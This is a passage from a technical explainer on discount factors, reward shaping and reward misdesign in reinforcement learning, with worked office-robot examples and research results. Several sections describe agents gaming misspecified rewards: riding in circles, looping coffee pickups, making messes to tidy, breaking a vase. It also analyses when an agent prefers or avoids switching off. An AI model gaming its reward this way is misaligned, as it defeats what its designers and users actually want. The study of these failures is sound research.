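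A planner with a low γₚ thus chooses from a smaller set, and noise in the data has fewer ways to mislead it. Let R be the largest reward, n the number of observations of each state-action pair, K the number of such pairs and N the number of policies in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan's loss at γₑ is at most

R(γₑ − γₚ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₚ)) + (2R / (1 − γₚ)²) × √(ln(2KN/δ) / 2n).

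The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it falls to zero as γₚ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γₚ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γₚ can therefore give the lowest total, and this best value increases with more data.

The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing γₚ. With ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and γₑ = 0.99, no plan can lose more than 100 points. If all 1,024 policies are included and δ is 0.05, the bound at γₚ = 0.99 does not drop below 100 until every state-action pair has been observed about 272,000 times.

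### A decision from five observations

The tidying problem shows both drawbacks. The robot loses 3 points when it tidies and earns 1 point for each step the lab is tidy, and the user evaluates it with a discount factor of γₑ = 0.99. The planner uses records of steps that began with a tidy lab to estimate p, the chance of a mess. It tidies if its estimate is below (4 − 3/γₚ)/3, where γₚ is the discount factor it plans with. This threshold is 0.32 at γₚ = 0.99 and 0.08 at γₚ = 0.8.

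A robot that keeps tidying earns 16.3 fewer points than one that waits if the true value of p is 0.4, and 60.3 more if it is 0.1. The table gives the chance that the planner makes the wrong choice.

| Records | γₚ | Tidies wrongly (p = 0.4) | Waits wrongly (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 34% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 8% | 41% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 16% | almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | almost 0 | 57% |

In this problem, the lower γₚ makes the robot less likely to invest. That helps when the data makes a bad investment look good, but hurts when the investment is sound. More data makes the robot pass up the sound investment more often here, because the estimate settles near 0.1 and the planner with γₚ = 0.8 tidies only when the estimate is below 0.08.

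### What Jiang and colleagues measured

To find out which effect is larger on average, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities and random average rewards between 0 and 1. For each MDP they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with eleven values of γₚ from 0 to 0.99, and scored every plan in the true MDP at γₑ = 0.99.

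The best γₚ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. Even the largest data sets had only about 25 observations per state-action pair. The upward trend appeared within nearly every MDP, so it wasn't just a product of averaging.

Those low numbers are probably due largely to the random MDPs. When each action can send the agent to any of half the states, the current choice soon stops mattering. In the earlier choice between 1 unit after 1 step and 3 units after 11 steps, the larger reward is best only when γ is above 0.896, so a planner using γ = 0.6 would choose wrongly even with a perfect model.

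In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a problem that limit this kind of loss when the model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. At 0, actions have no lasting effects and a planner can use γₚ = 0 without loss. In the office, a move succeeds 90% of the time and staying put never changes the room, so the figure is at least 1.8 and gives little assurance that the loss will be small.

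Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten this limit by counting only states where the short-horizon and long-horizon plans differ. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't see the whole state.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a search problem with an exact model. Their planner, UCT, samples possible futures from the current state, and the problem was too large to search fully. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth always produced the highest reward. The best depth increased with the number of samples, so having too few samples had much the same effect as having too little data.

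The designer can choose γₚ by cross-validation. This means splitting the data into three parts, planning with a model built from two of them, and scoring the plan at γₑ in a model built from the third, then rotating the parts and repeating. In experiments, no fixed γₚ was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed choice for each amount. One weakness is that a model built from a small validation set is biased, since too few observations can make the world look more predictable than it is.

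### Twenty thousand lines of Tetris

A planner with a perfect model can still make errors if it can't represent the values exactly, for instance when it writes them as a weighted sum of a few features. Petrik and Scherrer studied this case in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, using Tetris. A line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so γₑ is 1. They ran value iteration with standard features ten times for each discount factor and averaged the scores over 100 games per run.

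The resulting player cleared about 4,000 lines per game with γₚ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γₚ between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier results from methods of this family were around 6,000. This is the clearest gain in the literature discussed here, because the score is the undiscounted number of lines, which γₚ cannot directly inflate.

The reason a lower γₚ helps is less certain than the result itself. Standard error bounds for approximate planning improve at a lower γₚ, but Petrik and Scherrer show that these bounds can be a thousand times too high when γ is 0.999. They also suggest that a lower γₚ helps in Tetris because rewards are sparse. Each piece has four squares and a line has ten, so a player clears a line every 2.5 pieces on average, whereas errors in the estimated values enter at every step. Lowering γₚ should therefore remove more error than reward.

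Even so, for a long-run factor of 0.99, their calculation predicts a gain only if the approximation is very poor, with an error of at least 0.4 on a scale where assigning every state the same constant value would achieve 0.5. They recommend using the calculation for a first guess at γₚ and then searching for a better value by experiment.

### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a lower γₚ does inside a learning algorithm. *Regularisation* is any change that pulls estimates towards simpler answers so that they follow noise less closely. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that goes from state s to s′ with reward r moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′). The size of the move is a learning rate α times

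r + γₚV(s′) − V(s).

Multiplying this by γₑ/γₚ, and the learning rate by γₚ/γₑ, leaves the update unchanged. The expression becomes

(γₑ/γₚ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γₚ)/γₚ)V(s).

Apart from the larger reward, this is ordinary learning at γₑ with an added penalty of λV(s)², which pulls V(s) towards zero, where λ = (γₑ − γₚ)/(2γₚ). For example, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is the same as keeping it at 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1 and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05.

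Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems on a 4 × 4 grid, with γₑ = 0.99. A lower γₚ helped most when data was scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process mixed slowly, meaning that the starting state influenced later states for a long time. A standard penalty on parameter size, with γ unchanged, worked about as well.

They also trained simulated bodies to move, using at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored them without discounting. With 200,000 steps, a γₚ of around 0.99 was best, and with less experience, lower values were generally better. But the results varied widely between tasks, and sometimes the ordinary penalty helped more.

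Coverage needs to be even because each visit to a state applies the penalty once. The states with the least data, where noise is worst, therefore get the weakest correction.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, find the same flaw in planning with an estimated model. They prove that a planner at γₚ picks the same policy as one that keeps γₑ but assumes that, with probability

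ε = (γₑ − γₚ)/γₑ,

the next state comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the present state and action. This adds the same constant to every action's score, so it can't change the ranking. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives ε = 0.09. It is as if something picked the office up on one step in eleven and put it down in a random condition.

This is like adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 10 observations gets one and an action with 1,000 gets 100. A statistician would want to add the same number to both, so that the assumption matters less as evidence accumulates. Rathnam and colleagues report that adding a fixed number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over all next states, outperformed a lower γₚ across their test environments. A fixed number would also be better for an office robot with thousands of logged moves and only a few deliveries.

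### Shorter reasoning in language models

Developers who train language models to reason usually reward only a correct final answer. A correct answer after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) then scores the same as one after 200, though it takes far more computation. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer scores 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.67 after 400.

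If a model succeeds with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, its expected score for γ near 1 is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. In principle, then, answers can be shortened somewhat without losing accuracy.

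A γ that is too low favors quick methods over more accurate ones. For example, a quick method might be right 70% of the time after 100 tokens, and a careful one 90% of the time after 400. At γ = 0.999, the quick method scores 0.63 and the careful one 0.60. At γ = 0.9999, the scores are 0.69 and 0.86. The preference switches at about 0.9992, and longer reasoning would push that point closer to 1.

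Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on one test, because models left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, so that the model would not learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They gave the discounted models extra attempts in training where needed, since shorter answers contain less material to learn from.

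The tests were all in mathematics. Accuracy is the percentage of first answers that are correct, and length is in tokens.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discounted | Length, no discount | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
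| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
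| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The large gains on AMC and AIME are weaker evidence than they look, because these exams have few questions. AIME 2025 has 30, so Phi-4's gain is fewer than two questions.

The selection procedure also favoured this outcome, because Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. When they varied γ for a smaller model, low values did reduce accuracy, and *ProCredit* found the same on harder multi-turn tasks. These models are also old, and their answers are short by current standards. Across 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a γ of 0.999 would shrink the reward for a correct answer to 0.00005.

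### Judging the plan at the intended discount factor

A discount factor chosen for convenience can change the best plan without any sign of a problem. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deliberately uses this effect in a corridor task, where an agent is penalised for walking right towards a possible prize. At γ = 0.85, the prize no longer makes up for the penalties, so the best plan is to always go left and get zero reward. The paper uses this version to check that optimism alone didn't lead its method to go right.

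The same effect can hide a difference between planners. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values both information and reward with one that values only reward. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task, because a planner needed several observations before any of them led to more reward. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task.

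The loss from lowering γₚ is often abrupt. In the tidying problem with a mess probability of 0.1 and an exact model, planning at 0.9 gives the same plan as planning at 0.99, so it saves computation without losing reward. When planning at 0.8, the robot never tidies and loses 60.3 points at γₑ = 0.99.

When the model is reliable, the designer can check with little computation whether a plan made with γₚ is also optimal at γₑ. Solving one set of linear equations gives the plan's value at γₑ, and one round of policy improvement shows whether any other action would score higher. If none does, the plan is optimal at γₑ, however low γₚ was.

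Testing plans in the model used to make them is misleading when that model was estimated from little data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, plans tested this way appeared to keep improving as the planning discount factor γₚ rose to 0.99, but their true performance peaked at a lower γₚ and then declined. The comparison has to use the evaluation discount factor γₑ and either data the planner hasn't seen or trials in the real office.

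## Which changes to a reward change the plan

A designer who dislikes a plan can edit the reward and leave γ alone, but some edits don't change the plan. Multiplying every reward and action cost by the same positive number multiplies the return of every course of events by that number, so the best policy stays the best. If the designer doubles the office penalties but still deducts 1 point per move, the deduction becomes smaller relative to the penalties for mess and late coffee. The robot may then start making trips that weren't worthwhile before.

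Grand-Clément notes that adding the same number b to every reward also leaves the plan unchanged in a discounted task that never ends. Every policy's return rises by the same amount, b/(1 − γ). For example, the office reward lies between −9 and 0, so adding 9 moves it to between 0 and 9. At γ = 0.9, every value rises by 90, and the differences between actions stay the same.

### Adding an off switch

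Suppose the robot has one more action, which switches it off permanently, and it earns 0 on every step after that. With the original penalties, switching off in state s gives a return of R(s), the penalty for the present step. No policy can do better, because all later rewards are 0 or below, so switching off is optimal in every state. Working ties with it only if the office will be perfect from the next step on.

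Now the designer adds 9 to the reward of every working state. All rewards from working are then at least 0, so switching off is never better than working. The same change made no difference in the endless task, but here it reverses the plan because the off state doesn't get the extra 9. If it did, being off would be worth 90 and switching off would be optimal again.

How much the designer must add to each step's reward to keep the robot working depends on how well the robot can do. If its best working policy loses 2 points on every step, the robot switches off when the designer adds less than 2 and works when the designer adds more.

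In a task that can end, each step after the end has a reward of 0, so the designer has to decide how the other rewards compare with 0. Under the original penalties, a switched-off robot scores the same as a perfect office, and adding 9 to each penalty makes it score the same as the worst office. Neither reflects the user's preferences, since the user still wants coffee when the robot is off. A better model applies the office's penalties even after the robot switches off. Switching off then earns the same rewards as staying put forever, which a working robot can already do, so it offers no advantage whatever constant the designer adds.

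If a run ends after T steps, adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to its return. For b = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 6.5 points for 10 steps and 8.8 for 20. A positive constant therefore favours long runs and a negative one short runs. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still leaves the plan unchanged, because the reward of 0 after a run ends remains 0.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for an idealised agent that knows its environment's probabilities. In their model, the probabilities of what the agent will perceive next can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that it dies. They show that dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. The agent therefore avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are 0 or more,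 but seeks them if rewards are negative.

The sign of the reward also matters in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a common method on small grid tasks. When the inferred rewards were always positive, agents never learned the task and ran until the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end a run. When runs could end in other ways, agents with always-negative rewards ended them sooner but succeeded less often than agents with rewards designed to favour neither longer nor shorter runs.

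A benchmark can hide this bias if the bias suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two test tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward, which is +1 on every step in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends runs early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task. For rewards learned from people's comparisons, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests correcting the bias by including the steps after a run ends in the model, each with a reward of 0.

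### Paying for acts

The office reward pays for conditions, such as having no open coffee request. A designer might instead pay for acts. Suppose the robot earns 1 point each time it picks up coffee, and can also put the coffee back. It can then alternate the two actions for ever and earn

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

Suppose also that the user has one open request, that delivering the coffee earns 2 points once, and that the office is two moves away. The robot could pick up a cup, deliver it, walk back and then start the loop. That plan is worth 1 + 0.729 × 2 + 0.531 × 5.263 = 5.255, slightly less than the 5.263 for looping from the start. The robot therefore never delivers the coffee, although a delivery earns twice as much as a pickup. With the usual penalty of 3 points for each step a request stays open, it would deliver the coffee first and then run the loop while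 idle.

A reward of 1 point for each act of tidying makes a messy lab more valuable to the robot than a tidy one. A robot in the messiest lab can tidy four times, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 points, while a robot in the tidiest lab can earn none. If the robot could also make a mess, say by tipping out a bin, it would alternate between making messes and tidying them. The penalty i − 4 gives it no reason to do this, because it loses a point for each degree of mess on every step that the mess lasts.

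Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that gets a bonus each time it reaches the ball. These bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

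### Potential-based shaping

Designers add such bonuses because a learning agent may wander for a long time before it first earns the real reward. Adding rewards to guide it is known as *reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to do this without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s) for each state, a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Every move from s to s′ then earns an extra

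F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that, for any discounted MDP with finitely many states and any choice of Φ, a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

To prove it, take any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term goes to zero as T grows, because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's value in a given state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy also stays exactly as close to the optimum.

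In the office, let Φ be 1 when the robot holds coffee and 0 otherwise. Picking up a cup earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Putting it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 one step later, which discounting reduces to −0.9. The loop now earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

If the designer leaves γ out of the formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), picking up the cup earns 1 and putting it back loses 0.9 after discounting. Each loop then gains 0.1, and looping forever is worth 0.53.

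With the correct formula, a real delivery earns nothing extra either. The robot gets 0.9 for the pickup, loses 0.1 on each of the two moves and loses 1 on delivery, which after discounting comes to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0. The bonus only moves reward earlier, so that a learner gets a signal at the pickup instead of waiting for the delivery.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, every state's value becomes 0, and the expected immediate reward of an action is its original value minus that of the best action. In the coffee-and-mail problem, a robot with nothing in hand would receive 0 for getting coffee and −0.96 for picking up mail, so it could choose correctly without looking ahead. Finding V* requires solving the problem first, so in practice the designer has to use an estimate.

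### Potentials in tasks that end

The cancellation can fail when a run stops. Suppose the off state has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. Switching off then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the robot stays in the off state forever in the model, it loses 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 on every later step, and the discounted losses add up to 4.5, which cancels the gain. If the program stops counting when the robot switches off, the robot keeps the 4.5 points. The usual safeguard is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Marek Grześ.

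This rule also explains the trouble with adding 9. A potential of −90 in every state gives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−90) + 90 = 9 on each step, so in an endless task, adding a constant is a special case of potential-based shaping. But if the off state's potential has to be 0, the formula also gives 90 points for the move that switches the robot off. The plan changed because the designer added 9 to the working states but left out those 90 points.

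### Effects on learning

Ng and his colleagues tested shaping on grids where an agent lost 1 point per step until it reached the opposite corner. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential of each square was minus the number of steps from there to the goal, divided by 0.8. Agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping. They also learned faster with a potential half as large, although it was a poor estimate of the true values.

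In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(4.5 − n)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the approximate number of steps in the whole trip. For a 20-step trip, the potential rises from −18 at the start to −2 after the fourth flag. It also sped up learning, and it requires only a rough guess at t.

Eric Wiewiora explained in 2003 that the potential Φ matters so much because, for a learner that keeps its action values in a table, shaping with Φ has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this equivalence may not hold for neural networks.

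Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show how much learning can differ when the best policy doesn't. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with one gap, and could see only the squares near it. They compared two potentials, based on the straight-line distance to the goal and on the shortest safe path, with a bonus that paid for progress but didn't charge for moving away. These are averages over ten runs each, with a 7 × 7 view:

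| Extra reward | Final success rate | Early training runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Progress only | 0% | 7.7% |

With the progress-only bonus, stepping back and forth forever was worth about 2 points, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned this task or a similar one with a wall in place of the lava. The shortest-path potential helped because agents without a bonus mostly failed to find the gap. The evidence for this is borderline with the 7 × 7 view but stronger with a 5 × 5 view. The straight-line potential did not clearly change how fast agents learned.

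The extra deaths come from the rule that terminal states have a potential of 0. Both potentials are negative everywhere else, so a step into lava raises the potential. Halfway to the goal, that step earns 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet, so a guarantee about the best policy is not enough when mistakes during training do real damage.

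Shaping can also make learning fail. On the wall task with a 5 × 5 view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops, while all ten agents without shaping learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from the small reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. They added 1 to the potential, which turned this reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

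The potential can change during training if the extra reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), which uses the current potential for the state the agent leaves and the updated one for the state it reaches. The intermediate potentials then still cancel when the discounted rewards are added up. Bahrpeyma warns that they no longer cancel if a program stores old moves and later updates only one of the two potentials.

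Researchers now use AI models to write the potential or the whole reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that rewards language models write freely carry no such guarantee, and that bonuses paid on every step can favour longer runs. *TACO* (2026) uses differences in potential to credit individual steps when training language models to use tools. It calls the theorem a "soundness argument" for the method, because training departs from the exact formula. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) keeps to the formula but notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Its pilot experiment didn't use shaping, so the results aren't evidence that shaping from LLM feedback helps.

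### Other changes that keep the plan

Ng and his colleagues also proved the converse. If an added reward doesn't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some original reward it changes which policies are optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't be sure that any other added reward will leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Designers usually know something about which moves are possible, for instance that a robot moves only between neighbouring squares. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends the converse to many such cases. The condition is that whenever two different next states are possible, one action might lead to one and a different action to the other. A designer who knows that the robot moves on a grid, but doesn't know where the walls are, must still use a potential.

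When the transition probabilities are known exactly, some bonuses other than potential-based shaping are also safe. In the coffee-and-mail problem at γ = 0.9, a robot with nothing in hand prefers getting coffee by 0.96 points. A bonus of 0.7 for picking up mail only in that state doesn't change its choice. But if each coffee delivery succeeded 25% of the time instead of 30%, coffee's lead would be only 0.50, and the same bonus would make the robot pick up the mail first. Potential-based shaping is safe at either success rate.

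Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a known MDP. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Here Ψ is the value function under the new reward. The designer may choose any values at all, provided the old optimal actions achieve them and every other action falls short.

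Bahrpeyma reviews some methods that don't use a potential but still guarantee, under extra conditions, that the optimal plan stays the same. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer add any bonus during a run as long as all of it, adjusted for discounting, is subtracted by the end. A pickup bonus would then be safe in a task of fixed length, because every point the agent earned from the loop would be subtracted later.

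### What behaviour reveals about a reward

If many rewards lead to the same best plan, someone who watches the plan can't tell which of them produced it. This limits *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who sees every optimal action in every state can narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards that meet their condition.

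Suppose an observer knows that the robot in the coffee-and-mail problem earns a fixed number of points per step for each finished job, and that γ is 0.9. When the robot is carrying nothing, it gets coffee first, so coffee must be worth at least 2.23 times as much as mail. When it is carrying both items, it delivers the mail first, so coffee can be worth at most 3.33 times as much. Watching for longer won't narrow this range or reveal whether the points are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100.

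An observer can learn more about the reward from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than from one that always acts optimally. Imperfect agents are often modelled as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. At β = 1, if getting coffee is worth 0.96 points more than picking up mail, the robot gets coffee 2.6 times as often. An observer who knows β can calculate the difference in value from these frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

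That last ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Suppose a coffee delivery succeeds 30% of the time. A reward of 1 point for each success and a reward of 0.43 points for each failure both average 0.3 points per attempt, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the robot gets a better gripper and succeeds 90% of the time, the reward for success averages 0.9 points per attempt and the reward for failure averages 0.04. An observer who had inferred the reward for failure would predict the old robot's behaviour perfectly, but a new robot trained on that reward would score higher by spilling the coffee.

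## What an optimiser does about things the reward leaves out

A feature that the reward leaves out has a weight of zero, so a planner will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the reward includes.

Suppose the office robot earns 3 points per step while no coffee request is open, and nothing else affects its reward. It is holding a cup, and every action succeeds. A vase stands in the hallway. Walking around it gets the coffee to the user after five steps, and walking through it takes four. At γ = 0.9, the plans are worth:

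- through the vase: 3 × 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9) = 19.68
- around the vase: 3 × 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9) = 17.71

The shortcut gains 1.97 points, which is one extra reward of 3 discounted over four steps, so the robot breaks the vase. It would also break ten vases, or an irreplaceable one, because the totals would be the same. Even a gain of 0.02 points would be enough, which is what a robot holding a cup in the coffee-and-mail problem gains when the success rate of coffee deliveries rises from 30% to 30.1%.

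If the reward ignores the vase, changing the discount factor can't protect it, because the shortcut gains 3γ⁴ points, which is positive at every γ above 0. If the reward penalises breaking the vase, the robot's choice can depend on γ. Suppose the vase breaks on step 2 and the robot loses 0.1 points on that step and every later one. At γ = 0.9 the loss is 0.81 points and the gain is 1.97, so the robot still takes the shortcut. At γ = 0.99 the loss is 9.8 points and the gain is 2.9, so it walks around. To protect the vase at γ = 0.9, the designer needs a penalty of more than 0.243 points per step, or a single penalty of more than 2.43 points when the vase breaks.

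### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage, and published rewards suggest that designers also get obvious things wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They devised eight checks for rewards and examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers.

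One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could score both cars under nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of those nine.

A designer can easily, by accident, write a reward that scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a 10 km trip takes 1,000 steps, each step of progress earns 0.1 points, and a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50 points. If the penalty for crashing is 40 points, it finishes with 10, which is more than the parked car's zero.

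A second check finds the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. With a penalty of 100 in the same example, a completed trip earns 100 points and a crashed one −50. Driving then breaks even at one completed trip for every two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes would need a penalty of a million points. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

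These scores are undiscounted, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. Discounting makes the problem worse, because the crash comes after the progress. Without discounting, any crash penalty above 50 makes parking better than crashing in the example, but at γ = 0.99 the penalty has to be above about 1,500.

One defence of weak penalties is that, under a strong penalty, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true level during training.

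They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for instance by penalising lane changes, which can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely did this, and none discussed whether it changed the best policy. Another of their warning signs is a reward with missing features. For example, a reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort can produce harsh acceleration.

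People still check rewards largely by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, and considers some of them impractical to apply manually in complex traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward matches a person's preferences between sets of outcomes, but warns that the score is unreliable if the stated preferences are wrong.

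### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. To study the effects of this practice, Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

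These four numbers could express the task exactly, so the reward did not have to leave anything out. Even so, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task when food and water were in opposite corners. The figure was 17% when food and water were in adjacent corners.

The most common mistake was to rank the four conditions by how good they seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. If food and water are nine steps apart, a round trip earns about 10 points for ten steps of eating, loses 9 on the thirsty walk back to the water, and earns 2.7 on the next walk to the food. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or roughly 0.13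 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. Drinking without a break earns at least 0.17 per step.

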